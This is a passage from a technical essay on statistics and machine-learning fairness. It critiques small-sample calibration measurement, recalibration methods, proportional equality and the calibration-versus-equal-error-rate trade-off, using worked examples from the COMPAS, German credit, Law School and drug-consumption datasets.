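With a single bin, the ECE is the difference between a group's average score and its observed base rate. A group of 19 people is too small for more than one bin, and even then the standard error can reach 11 points. The difference shows whether scores are too high or too low for the group overall, but it misses errors that cancel across the range, such as scores too low for low-risk people and too high for high-risk people. The signed measure of Elzayn and Goldin has the same limitation.

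Calibration regression can detect this pattern with only two numbers, a and b:

log odds of outcome = a + b × log odds of score.

A calibrated score has an intercept a = 0 and a calibration slope b = 1. If b is below 1, the scores are too extreme. Temperature scaling is the special case with a = 0 and b = 1/T.

Estimating the slope requires far more data than these groups contain. In simulations of a well-calibrated medical model, *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that 461 patients, about 100 of whom had the condition, gave a 95 percent interval for the slope with an average width of 0.46. Interval width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so 19 people would give a width of around 2. An interval centered on the ideal slope of 1 would then run from about 0, which means the score has no relation to the outcome, to about 2. The validation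 set in the 6:1:1 split is the same size as the test set, so Brahmbhatt and colleagues also fitted the smaller German group's temperature on about 19 people.

Medical statisticians calculate in advance how many people they need to measure calibration. In one example from *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, estimating the calibration slope precisely enough to be useful takes 949 people, and estimating the ratio of observed to predicted cases takes 423. According to *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, estimating the whole calibration curve precisely may take a very large sample, and the curve should at least be precise near the thresholds that matter for decisions. A sample that is large enough overall can still include too few people from some groups. In a kidney-injury study described in *A decomposition of Fisher's information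 to inform sample size*, the recommended minimum of 511 patients would include about 13 Asian and 18 Hispanic patients.

Any measure of calibration error needs a confidence interval. Petersen and colleagues use the bootstrap, drawing 200 samples with replacement from the people in a group and recomputing the debiased error for each sample. They report an interval for every group but no single figure for the difference between groups. However, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, found that bootstrap intervals contain the true error less often than they should, especially when that error is small. One reason to expect this is that resampling adds chance variation to what was already in the original sample. This biases an ordinary ECE further upward, so the interval can lie entirely above zero even for a calibrated model.

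To avoid this problem, the analyst can keep the scores, draw each person's outcome at random with the probability given by the score, and compute the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs to expect if the model were perfectly calibrated for that group. An observed ECE inside this range is no evidence of miscalibration, but in a group of 19 it is little evidence of calibration either, since a badly miscalibrated model's ECE could easily fall inside the range too.

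*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that common summaries of the gaps between groups are also biased upward, because they include chance differences. For the two German test groups, even a perfectly calibrated model would produce an average difference of roughly 8 to 10 points between the groups' mean errors.

The problem worsens when an analyst searches many groups for the worst one. Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, predicted which Californian households owned a tablet computer and measured calibration in up to 1,000 subgroups. Their measure is the largest total error over any range of scores. Recalibration reduced it from 0.057 to 0.004 for the whole population, but the highest value in any subgroup rose from 0.41 to 0.53. The high values came mostly from noise in tiny subgroups.

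With each subgroup's result weighted by its expected noise, the worst value fell from 0.057 to 0.017 after recalibration, as one would hope. But the weighting also shrinks real errors in small groups, which are often the errors a fairness test is meant to detect. The weighted figure is useful for tracking progress across many groups, but a study of one minority should report that group's own error and its uncertainty interval.

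### Testing on more of the data

A better estimator cannot make up for having too few people, but all four datasets contain more people than a single test set uses. An analyst can divide the data into eight parts, train on seven, score the eighth, and repeat until everyone has a score from a model that was not trained on them. The smaller group in the German credit data then has about 150 people instead of 19, and the standard error of its observed frequency falls from 11 percentage points to 4. For the 165 people in the drug-consumption data who are not white, the standard error is about 3 points.

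Pooling scores from eight models tests the training method rather than any one model. That suits most papers on these datasets, since their models aren't meant to be used. Repeating the process with different splits makes the result depend less on how the data happened to be divided, but it adds no new people. Even with all 150 people, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.08 over ten bins, so the analyst still needs a debiased estimate or a simulated range.

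For German credit and drug consumption, I would report the smaller group's average score alongside its base rate, with an interval, and would not compare its ECE with the larger group's.

### Calibrated but uninformative scores

A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful, for example by giving everyone their group's base rate. Pleiss and colleagues prove that, among all calibrated scores for a group, the base rate produces the highest weighted total of false positives and false negatives, whatever the weights. Conversely, Petersen and colleagues describe a model that ranks people perfectly but is very badly calibrated. It assigns slightly less than 0.5 to everyone without the outcome and slightly more than 0.5 to everyone with it.

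In a small test group, a useless model can have a lower ECE than an informative, perfectly calibrated one. Suppose a group of 19 people has a base rate of 50 percent. The useless model gives everyone a score of 0.5, while the other gives perfectly calibrated scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

| Expected result | Everyone gets 0.5 | Exact, informative scores |
|---|---|---|
| ECE over ten bins | 0.09 | 0.21 |
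| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first model has a lower ECE because it puts all 19 people in one bin, while the second spreads them over ten. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) reports the same effect, that with little data a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher calibration error than a mediocre one. It recommends considering accuracy as well.

A calibration method that draws scores towards the group average could benefit in the same way. An ECE therefore needs to be accompanied by a measure of predictive value for the same group. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell people apart, so it rises if a method improves calibration by discarding too much information. The AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, so recalibration that preserves their order does not change it. The AUC is also imprecise in a small group. In the medical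 example that required 949 people for the slope, an AUC interval of width 0.1 required 347, so 19 people would give a width of about 0.4.

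## Adding a calibration constraint and reading its cost in accuracy

To measure the effect of a calibration constraint, researchers have to compare models trained with and without it. On data like these, the unconstrained model is often fairly well calibrated already, so the constraint can improve calibration only slightly, and a small improvement is hard to detect with a test set of a few hundred people.

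### What ordinary training already achieves

Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 80 percent of the 7,214 defendants in ProPublica's two-year table, using seven features and no fairness constraint. Its scores were largely calibrated by sex, race and age, except in score ranges with too few people to judge. They also measured the sufficiency gap, the average difference, among people with similar scores, between a group's outcome rate and everyone's outcome rate. The gap by race shrank as they trained on more people, while the gap by sex stayed at about 0.03 throughout.

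Chance probably explains much of that 0.03 gap. The researchers divided the scores into eight ranges, so a test set of about 1,440 people puts about 180 in each. If a fifth of them are women, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.02. The two-year table also contains the surplus recidivists, so the scores are calibrated to an inflated rearrest rate.

The result depends on the model being flexible enough, having enough training data, and using features that capture most of what group membership would add to the prediction. The last condition matters because people with identical records can have different risks in different groups. If the risk is 50 percent in one group and 30 percent in another of equal size, a model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts 40 percent for everyone. That prediction is off by ten percentage points in both groups, however much data the model is trained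 on.

A small group also limits how far any learning algorithm can reduce the calibration gap. Liu and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the gap shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training examples from the group, so halving it can take four times as many people.

Later work on other datasets mostly agrees that ordinary training is a strong baseline, though it does not guarantee multicalibration (calibration in many overlapping groups at once). *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) tested six kinds of model on tables of income, credit, mortgage and medical data, and found that models trained on ordinary labels often had only small multicalibration violations. In *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025), ordinary training left little room for improvement on one dataset,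 but post-processing lowered the error on the others.

### Correcting each group's scores after training

A correction applied after training adjusts a group's scores. It is fitted to that group's scores and outcomes in data the model has not seen. In theory, this does not increase squared error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2018 proof that post-processing can make any score multicalibrated while only reducing its squared loss, if the corrected model is allowed to be more complex. In practice, the loss of accuracy comes from fitting the correction to too few people.

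The three usual corrections differ in how much they can change:

| Separate correction for each group | What it fits | Can it repair a wrong average score? | Decisions at a cutoff of 0.5 | Ranking within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One number | Not in general | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Logistic | Two numbers | Yes | Can change | Unchanged if b is positive |
| Isotonic | A rising step function | Yes | Can change | Unchanged except for new ties |

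*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended temperature scaling as the simplest, fastest and often most effective of the methods it tested. Temperature scaling divides the log odds of every score by a positive number T. This cannot change the sign of the log odds, so no score crosses 0.5. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved that temperature scaling is the only linear correction that never changes a model's predicted class.

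The same property prevents it from correcting some errors. Suppose half of a group scores 0.6 and the other half 0.4, while the real rates are 80 and 60 percent:

| Score | Real rate | With T = 2 | With T = 0.5 | With a = 0.90, b = 1.21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The group's average score is 20 points too low, and temperature scaling leaves it at 0.50 for every T. The last column uses a logistic correction (Platt scaling), which replaces each score's log odds with a + b × log odds, as in a calibration regression. The intercept a shifts the whole group's scores up or down. Here it raises them, which corrects the low average and also moves the lower half above 0.5, changing their predicted class. Accuracy rises from 60 to 70 percent because most of those people do have the outcome.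 Temperature scaling changes no predicted classes, so it preserves the wrong decisions along with the correct ones.

Temperature scaling also preserves decisions only when the decision threshold is 0.5. The German credit cost matrix implies refusing anyone whose risk exceeds one in six. With T = 2, an applicant's score rises from 0.10 to 0.25, which crosses that threshold and turns an approval into a refusal.

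Using one calibration correction for all groups can fail where separate corrections would work. *Beyond Confidence* (2023) sorted inputs by how unusual they were and found that using a single temperature for all of them improves calibration on average but may hurt certain groups. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing procedure for clinical risk models, fits a separate logistic correction to each group.

Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It sorts people by score, and wherever the outcome rate drops, it merges neighbors and averages their outcomes. For five people with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 in order of score, it merges the second and third and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This can correct errors of almost any shape, but it can also produce extreme scores from very little data. In this example, three of the five people get a score of exactly 0 or 1 based on only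 one or two outcomes.

All three methods need enough people. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) warns that with too little held-out data, the guarantee can be too weak to be meaningful. For the 19 people in the smaller German credit validation group, a logistic correction would set the average score to their observed base rate, which has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so the correction could easily add a larger error than it removes.

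Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting even a single temperature, T, can fail. If the model classifies everyone in the validation group correctly, the best-fitting T falls to zero, which pushes every score to 0 or 1. A model with 86 percent accuracy has about a 6 percent chance of classifying 19 people without an error. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by never allowing T to fall below 1.

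### Penalizing miscalibration during training

The group-weighted penalties in Brahmbhatt and colleagues' study come from earlier work on neural networks. The simplest, DCA, is the difference between accuracy and average confidence, where confidence is the probability the model gives to its predicted class:

DCA = |share of correct predictions − average confidence|.

DCA is the gap between a group's average confidence and its accuracy. If a group's predictions are right 70 percent of the time with an average confidence of 0.8, its DCA is 0.1. The researchers compute DCA for each group and take a weighted average. A related penalty, MDCA, compares average predicted and observed frequencies for each class. With two classes, it reduces to the difference between the average score and the base rate. Both penalties treat a group as one large bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

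MMCE, the maximum mean calibration error, compares people in pairs. Each person has an error c − r, where r is the confidence and c is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty multiplies the errors of two people and gives more weight to pairs with similar confidence:

MMCE² = average over pairs of (c₁ − r₁)(c₂ − r₂) × exp(−|r₁ − r₂| / 0.4).

Two wrong predictions made with confidence 0.8 contribute 0.64 to the total, while one right and one wrong contribute −0.16. The total is large when predictions with similar confidence mostly err in the same direction, so MMCE can detect errors that would cancel out in DCA's average. *Improved Trainable Calibration Method for Neural Networks on Medical Imaging Classification* (2020) explains that a reweighted version, MMCE-W, exists because correct predictions usually outnumber wrong ones, and this imbalance can limit the original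 penalty.

The way Brahmbhatt and colleagues extended MMCE to groups has a flaw. They average the pairs within group 0, within group 1 and between the two groups, and combine the three averages:

penalty² = (1 − ρ)² × M₀₀ + ρ² × M₁₁ + 2ρ(1 − ρ) × M₀₁.

Suppose everyone has a confidence of 0.8, but predictions are right 70 percent of the time in group 0 and 90 percent in group 1. The average errors are −0.1 and +0.1, so in large groups M₀₀ and M₁₁ are both 0.01 and M₀₁ is −0.01. With ρ at one half, the penalty is

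0.0025 + 0.0025 − 0.005 = 0.

Both groups are miscalibrated by ten points, but the MMCE penalty is zero. Changing ρ changes each group's weight, but opposite errors can still cancel because the formula measures the calibration of a reweighted population. The DCA version correctly gives 0.1 in the same example. Dropping the term for pairs from different groups would fix the MMCE version.

### Proportional equality and the doctor example

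Group calibration was also supposed to deliver fairness, which Brahmbhatt and colleagues measured by proportional equality (PE). Their lemma has a short proof. Take everyone in a group with a score of p. If the score is calibrated for the group, a fraction p of them have the outcome. Averaging both quantities over all the scores in the group gives

average score in the group = base rate of the group.

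This holds for every group, so the ratio of two groups' average scores equals the ratio of their base rates, and PE is zero.

They illustrate PE with an invented model that classifies people as doctors or nurses:

| | Women who are doctors | Men who are doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 20% | 70% |
| Model | 15% | 80% |

The definition compares the ratio between the groups in the data with the ratio in the predictions, for each class, and takes the larger difference:

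doctors: |0.70/0.20 − 0.80/0.15| = |3.50 − 5.33| = 1.83

nurses: |0.30/0.80 − 0.20/0.85| = |0.38 − 0.24| = 0.14

PE is therefore about 1.83. The paper gives 0.396 because its worked example divides each group's predicted rate by that group's actual rate, and then compares the results. This slip does not affect the lemma, since both versions are zero when every average score equals the base rate. But the two versions are different measures, and the paper does not make clear which one its experiments used. The printed formula also depends on which group comes first, and would give a PE of 1.58 with women in the numerator.

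In the same example, a model that labels 20 percent of women and 70 percent of men as doctors counts as perfectly fair under PE, because PE penalizes only departures from the inequality already in the data.

Biswas and Mukherjee (2020), in *Ensuring Fairness under Prior Probability Shifts*, used PE for a different purpose, to handle base rates that change between training and use. In their COMPAS example, the share of reoffenders rose between 2013 and 2014 from 33 to 64 percent among white defendants and from 49 to 71 percent among Black defendants. This increase comes from the surplus recidivists in ProPublica's two-year table.

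Biswas and Mukherjee also calculated both ratios on the same test data, but Brahmbhatt and colleagues take the actual ratio from the training data and the predicted ratio from the test data. With this change, a model that predicted all 125 outcomes in the German credit test set correctly would still have a PE of about 0.2 on average, because the smaller group has only 19 people and its base rate differs by chance from the rate in training. A model that gave everyone their group's base rate from the training data would have a PE of exactly zero.

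### The experiment on all four datasets

Brahmbhatt and colleagues trained a neural network with two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, for 500 epochs (passes through the training data). They compared ordinary training with seven alternatives. Four used the penalties DCA, MDCA, MMCE and MMCE-W. The other three replaced the usual loss with label smoothing, which softens the 0 and 1 labels, or with one of two focal losses, which give less weight to confident, correct predictions. They also fitted a separate temperature for each group after every epoch.

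The temperatures improved the ECE by only 2.29 percent on COMPAS and by 0.33 to 0.61 percent on the other three datasets. The training-time methods did more. These are the results when the researchers selected for the lowest ECE:

| Dataset | Best method | ECE | Accuracy | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | MMCE-W | 25.60% better | −1.93% | 871% worse |
| German credit | DCA | 12.25% better | +0.08% | 342% worse |
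| Law School | DCA | 21.25% better | −0.94% | 60% worse |
| Drug consumption | DCA | 18.90% better | −1.08% | 7,122% worse |

When they selected for the lowest PE, calculated from the scores, the picture reversed:

| Dataset | Best method | PE | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | MMCE | 92.53% better | −2.67% | 24% worse |
| German credit | MDCA | 96.95% better | −10.93% | 41% worse |
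| Law School | DCA | 97.48% better | −46.35% | 107% worse |
| Drug consumption | MMCE-W | 82.12% better | −7.81% | 5% worse |

At face value, adding calibration has little effect on accuracy, while adding PE lowers it substantially. The small effect of calibration is plausible, because in theory calibration and accuracy need not conflict. Read as relative changes, the accuracy losses amount to about nine more wrong decisions among 660 defendants, two more among 228 students and two more among 236 survey respondents. On German credit, the gain is a tenth of one decision among 125 borrowers. None of these changes is clearly different from zero.

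The temperatures may have had little effect because of how they were fitted, rather than because of the method itself. Brahmbhatt and colleagues used the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001 for at most 500 epochs. Adam typically moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate per update. If T started at 1 and each epoch was a single update, T could have moved by only about 0.05, enough to change a score of 0.80 to 0.79. Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting T is a convex problem with a single best value in all but a few cases, so it is easy to fit directly.

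Combining the temperatures with the training-time methods made little difference either. The improvement in ECE rose from 12.25 to 13.35 percent on German credit but fell slightly on the other three datasets.

### Why calibration and PE came apart

The lemma applies to perfect calibration within each group, but the experiment measured something weaker. Its ECE pools the two groups and uses confidence in the predicted class, so it can fall while a group's average score moves away from its base rate. On COMPAS, the best-performing penalty doesn't require calibration within each group either, because it lets errors in the two groups cancel, so the result doesn't show that calibration by race improved.

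PE is also very sensitive when one outcome is rare in a group. In the drug data, 17 percent of the smaller group and 21 percent of the larger one lack the outcome, a ratio of 1.24. If the model's average prediction for the smaller group rose from 17 to 18 percent and everything else were exact, the ratio would fall to 1.17 and PE would rise from zero to about 0.07, but the ECE would barely change.

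This helps explain the figure of 7,122 percent. If the baseline PE was 0.001, the result after selecting for ECE would be 0.072. An error of about one point in one group's average score could produce that value. Percentages of a number that close to zero are almost useless for judging how unfair a model is. Absolute values would have shown whether the ratio was wrong by 0.07 or by 0.7.

The baseline could have been that small because PE depends on a couple of averages. As those averages drift between epochs, the predicted ratio can pass close to the target by accident. Choosing the epoch with the lowest PE will therefore often find an accidental match, which is no reason to expect the individual scores to be calibrated. The ECE seldom comes near zero because it adds up absolute gaps over many bins.

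Some of the models that scored best on PE were less accurate than predicting the same outcome for everyone. The best accuracy that Brahmbhatt and colleagues report for any training-time method on Law School is about 85 percent. A relative loss of 46.35 percent reduces that to about 46 percent, while predicting that every student passes would be right 53 percent of the time. On the drug data, the same calculation gives about 77 percent, compared with 79 percent for always predicting the more common outcome.

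The Law School result may come from an almost untrained network, which would give nearly the same score to everyone. The base rates by sex in this resampled file are 51 and 55 percent, so giving every student a score of 0.5 already yields a PE of 0.08. The 46 percent loss is thus a poor estimate of how much accuracy must be given up for proportional equality. It shows what can happen when someone selects a model by PE without checking whether it predicts the outcome.

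The loss in accuracy also depends on whether PE is calculated from scores or decisions. On German credit, the model with the lowest score-based PE was 10.93 percent less accurate than the baseline, while the model with the lowest decision-based PE was 1.11 percent more accurate. On COMPAS, the loss grew from 2.67 percent with scores to 12.2 percent with decisions.

### Choosing the epoch on the test data

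Brahmbhatt and colleagues picked the best epoch for each measure on the test set, so their reported figures include the luck of the winner.

The methods did not have equal chances to be lucky. Ordinary training has no λ or ρ to adjust, so each random seed gives 500 candidate models. For each penalty, the researchers tried 12 values of λ and several values of ρ:

| Dataset | Settings of λ and ρ | Candidate models per seed for one penalty |
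|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 72 | 36,000 |
| German credit | 132 | 66,000 |
| Law School | 60 | 30,000 |
| Drug consumption | 144 | 72,000 |

Suppose, as an invented example, that every model has the same true calibration and the measured ECE varies by chance around 0.080, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The lowest of ten independent measurements would average 0.065. The lowest of 1,000 would average 0.048, which looks like a 26 percent improvement. Models from neighboring epochs are similar, so 36,000 candidates are equivalent to far fewer independent measurements, though the exact number is unknown. Still, selection alone could produce improvements of 12 to 26 percent.

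The best model's accuracy on German credit may also be overstated. It is about 86 percent, while results in the mid-70s are more usual for this dataset. With 125 people in the test set, the standard error of an accuracy near 75 percent is almost four points, so the best of many thousand candidates can easily look much better than it is.

Another set of curves shows the best combinations of ECE and PE among models within five points of the highest accuracy. On every dataset, at least one training-time method, usually MMCE or MMCE-W, had a better curve than ordinary training, while the focal losses did worse on most datasets. The accuracy limit removes useless models, which makes this a better comparison than the two tables. The comparison still pools results from every setting, seed and epoch on the test data, so a method with more settings has more chances to extend its curve.

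In a fairer experiment, the analyst would choose λ, ρ and the epoch on validation data, give every method a similar number of tries, and use the test set once. On German credit, prediction loss over the whole validation set would be a more stable basis for these choices than ECE computed on 19 people. The results should also give PE in absolute terms.

### Evidence from 2026

In newer work, Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on COMPAS and German credit, starting with one feature and adding more, and calibrated the scores for the whole population with isotonic regression. As the models became more accurate, the net total of two faults shrank: miscalibration within groups and unequal average scores among people with the same outcome.

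Adding a penalty on the unequal averages increased miscalibration and lowered accuracy. This reverses the usual experiment, because it sacrifices calibration to gain something else. The result fits the theory that calibration and accuracy tend to improve together, but it does not show that adding a calibration penalty to an already well-trained model would raise its accuracy.

Benger and Ligett used the published COMPAS scores instead of training a model. They assumed that each score means the same risk for Black and white defendants, then looked for the most accurate yes-or-no rule with predictive parity. Requiring predictive parity lowered accuracy from 66.29 to 65.63 percent. This result doesn't depend on a choice of epoch or a small test set. But because they assumed the scores were already calibrated, it measures only the accuracy lost by extending calibration to decisions.

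*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) compared methods that target other fairness measures on COMPAS. An unconstrained model was 68.1 percent accurate. One constrained method reached 67.4 percent, a loss of 0.7 points, and another reached 59.5 percent, a loss of 8.6 points. Brahmbhatt and colleagues' best-calibrated COMPAS model lost about 1.3 points, which is near the low end of that range.

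## Requiring equal error rates as well as calibration

Requiring calibration need not reduce accuracy much, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ between groups, only a perfect predictor can have both calibration and equal error rates.

### Why the two requirements conflict

A score between 0 and 1 can be partly wrong, so the theorem uses average errors. A group's false positive error is the average score among its members without the outcome. Its false negative error is the average of 1 minus the score among its members with the outcome. If every score were 0 or 1, these would be the ordinary false positive and false negative rates.

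In a group with base rate m, a calibrated score averages m. A share 1 − m of the group lacks the outcome and a share m has it, so

(1 − m) × false positive error + m × (1 − false negative error) = m.

Rearranging gives

false negative error = [(1 − m) / m] × false positive error.

In the earlier example, where everyone scores 0.6 or 0.2, group A has a base rate of 40 percent and errors of 0.33 and 0.50, so the second error is 1.5 times the first. Group B has a base rate of 30 percent and errors of 0.26 and 0.60, so the second is 2.33 times the first. This proves the theorem, because the groups could have the same two errors only if the second were both 1.5 and 2.33 times the first, which requires both errors to be zero.

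The derivation uses only each group's average score. *Beyond Incompatibility* gives a similar proof and notes that the theorem does not need calibration at every score. When base rates differ, proportional equality (PE) can be zero for both outcomes only if each group's average score equals its base rate. A model with zero PE for both outcomes therefore cannot have equal error rates either, unless it predicts perfectly.

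Chouldechova proved a version for yes-or-no decisions. If v is the share of selected people who have the outcome, then

false positive rate = [m / (1 − m)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − false negative rate).

Suppose that, among both Black and white defendants, 61 percent of those with a higher-risk COMPAS rating were rearrested, and 38 percent of those rearrested had a lower-risk rating. If the base rate of rearrest was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, the false positive rates would still be 42 percent and 26 percent, respectively.

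### Equalizing one kind of error

Calibration is compatible with equality of a single error, or of one weighted sum of the two. Pleiss and colleagues proposed a simple way to get it. They assume that nobody can improve the score of the group with the larger error, so they make the other group's score worse. For a random share of that group, they replace each person's score with the group's base rate. The score stays calibrated because the people chosen are a random sample, and the outcome occurs among them at the base rate. The share to replace is

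(larger error − smaller error) / (error if everyone got the base rate − smaller error).

If the two groups' false positive errors are 0.25 and 0.20, and the better-served group has a base rate of 0.30, the share is (0.25 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20), or half of that group.

In the example with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, the method can equalize false negative rates only by giving everyone in group A the group's base rate as a score, which raises its false negative rate from 0.50 to 0.60. It cannot equalize false positive rates, because group B's would have to rise from 0.26 to 0.33, and giving everyone in group B the base rate raises it only to 0.30.

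Pleiss and colleagues dislike their own solution because it harms one group without helping the other and discards information about people chosen at random. But they prove that if the starting scores are the best available, no other calibrated scores satisfy the constraint with lower errors. They also prove that calibrated scores cannot equalize two different weighted sums of the error rates unless prediction is perfect.

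They tried the method on three datasets:

- Adult, the income-prediction dataset. They equalized false negative errors between women and men and kept the scores roughly calibrated, but the gap in false positive errors grew.
- A heart-disease dataset of 906 adults. They counted a false negative as three times as bad as a false positive and compared middle-aged people with seniors. The weighted errors were nearly equal from the start, so the method changed little. The two groups could still suffer different kinds of error.
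- COMPAS, where they tried to equalize false positive errors between Black and white defendants using the published scores. They found this impossible. Two methods that targeted equalized odds did match the error rates, but the scores lost their calibration.

### How informative the score has to be

The COMPAS result follows from how weakly the score predicts rearrest. For a calibrated score, let s be the share of the outcome's variance that the score explains within a group. It is 0 if everyone gets the base rate and 1 for perfect prediction. A formula in Pleiss and colleagues' appendix simplifies to

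false positive error = m × (1 − s)

false negative error = (1 − m) × (1 − s).

In the 5,278-person file, withholding every white defendant's score raises their false positive error to their base rate, 0.39, and no further. The error for Black defendants, whose base rate is 0.52, must therefore be 0.39 or less to begin with:

0.52 × (1 − s) ≤ 0.39, so s ≥ 0.25.

COMPAS falls well short of explaining 25 percent of the variance in rearrest. In ProPublica's data, the split into low-risk and higher-risk ratings explains 8 percent among Black defendants and 9 percent among white defendants. The ten-point score is more informative, with an AUC of about 0.69. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread among people with and without a new arrest, that AUC corresponds to about 11 percent, and reaching 25 percent would take an AUC of about 0.79.

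At 11 percent, the false positive error is about 0.47 for Black defendants and 0.35 for white defendants. Discarding all of COMPAS's information about white defendants would close only a third of the gap. Pleiss and colleagues conclude that the most meaningful improvement would be to make the score more accurate for Black defendants, using more data or more relevant features.

The same calculation shows how strict the requirement is on the other datasets. The requirement applies to the group with the higher base rate for equal false positive errors, and to the group with the lower base rate for equal false negative errors.

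| Groups and outcome | Base rates | Variance to explain for equal false positive errors | For equal false negative errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS by race, new arrest | 52%, 39% | 25% | 22% |
| COMPAS by race, corrected table | 43%, 30% | 29% | 18% |
| German credit, Brahmbhatt and colleagues' groups, good loan | 72%, 60% | 17% | 30% |
| Law School by sex, balanced file, passing | 55%, 51% | 7% | 8% |
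| Law School, white and Black examinees, passing | 97%, 78% | 20% | 85% |
| Drug consumption by race, Brahmbhatt and colleagues' outcome | 83%, 79% | 5% | 19% |
| Cannabis in the past year by sex, estimated | 65%, 41% | 37% | 41% |

Law School can be one of the easiest datasets or one of the hardest on which to equalize error rates while keeping calibration, depending on the file used and the groups compared. In Wightman's figures, a score would have to explain 85 percent of the variance in passing among Black examinees to equalize false negative errors between them and white examinees. If the researcher coded failure as 1, the last two columns would be swapped.

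### An identity for the total

The theorem rules out perfect equality, but a user may care more about how large the remaining gaps have to be. Pleiss and colleagues proved that a score with near-calibration and nearly equal error rates must be nearly perfect, but their bound is too loose to use. For base rates of 0.4 and 0.3, it multiplies the permitted gaps by about three million. They say they did not intend the bound to be tight.

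Elzayn and Goldin found an exact relation. It covers any score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, whether or not it is calibrated by group:

miscalibration + imbalance = Brier score × d.

Here d is the group's share of the people who have the outcome minus its share of the people who don't. Miscalibration is the difference in outcome rates between the two groups at the same score, averaged over scores. Imbalance is the difference in average score between the groups among people with the same outcome, averaged over the two outcomes. Both averages give more weight to scores or outcomes with many people and an even mix of the two groups.

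The proof divides the covariance between outcome and group membership into parts:

variance of outcome × d = miscalibration + imbalance + variance of score × d.

For a calibrated score, the variance of the outcome minus the variance of the score is the Brier score, which gives the identity.

ProPublica's table of COMPAS ratings has enough information to check it. Of the 2,867 people with a new arrest, 66.3 percent are Black, compared with 54.7 percent of the 3,283 without one, so d is 0.116. To turn the ratings into a calibrated score, give everyone the rearrest rate for their rating, which is 0.62 for higher-risk and 0.32 for low. The Brier score is then 0.226, and the right side of the identity is 0.226 × 0.116 = 0.0263. The left side has four parts:

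| Gap between Black and white defendants | Size | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest rate, higher-risk rating | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.0038 |
| Rearrest rate, low rating | 0.061 | 0.127 | 0.0078 |
| Average score, people with a new arrest | 0.059 | 0.104 | 0.0062 |
| Average score, people without one | 0.064 | 0.132 | 0.0085 |
| Total | | | 0.0263 |

The upper two rows are the gaps Northpointe considered small, and the lower two correspond to the gaps ProPublica reported. By this measure, miscalibration accounts for 44 percent of the total. Some of the miscalibration comes from the width of the rating categories, and the counts include the surplus recidivists. Removing the miscalibration while keeping the same Brier score would raise the imbalance from 0.0147 to 0.0263. Halving the Brier score would halve the total, which is why Elzayn and Goldin regard accuracy and fairness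 as complements.

### What fairness methods did to the total

On COMPAS, German credit and two other datasets, the total fell as Elzayn and Goldin added features to their models, and it closely followed the formula. Since the formula is a theorem, this mainly confirms that recalibrating the scores and sorting them into 20 bins was accurate enough.

Their experiment with existing fairness methods is more informative, because the identity doesn't determine how a method will divide the total or how much accuracy it will lose. They used two toolkits, Fairlearn and AIF360. The Fairlearn methods imposed one of five constraints during training, including demographic parity and equalized odds. The AIF360 methods reweighted the training data or changed the model's outputs afterwards. On both COMPAS and German credit, methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other.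 These methods also tended to lower accuracy, which increased the total.

Elzayn and Goldin found a similar shift on COMPAS when they penalized a logistic regression only for imbalance among people with a new arrest. As that gap shrank, the gap among people without a new arrest reversed direction. On some of the other datasets, both gaps improved together. They report all of these results as charts, so the size of the shifts is hard to compare with other papers.

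Elzayn and Goldin call the right side of the identity the "total unfairness budget", but it is a net figure. Every gap has a sign, and gaps in opposite directions cancel. Take two groups of equal size, each with half its members at a score of 0.2 and half at 0.8:

| Score | Outcome rate, group A | Outcome rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The score is calibrated overall and both groups have a base rate of 50 percent, so the budget is zero. But the groups' outcome rates differ by 20 percentage points at each score, and their average scores differ by 12 points among people with the same outcome. When base rates are nearly equal, as they are for men and women in the Law School dataset, a total near zero is therefore no evidence that a model treats the groups alike, and the separate gaps have to be reported as well.

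The identity also fails if the score is not calibrated overall. Adding 0.1 to every score of a calibrated model raises the Brier score by 0.01 but does not change any gap between the groups.

### Allowing small gaps

Several researchers think the impossibility results have discouraged people too much. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and might accept a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points. They looked for decision rules with nearly equal false positive rates, false negative rates and precision (the share of selected people who have the outcome).

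They started with accuracy in place of precision, because the algebra is simpler. With a tolerance of γ and a base-rate difference of D, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that satisfy the constraints is

4γ/D − 4γ²/D².

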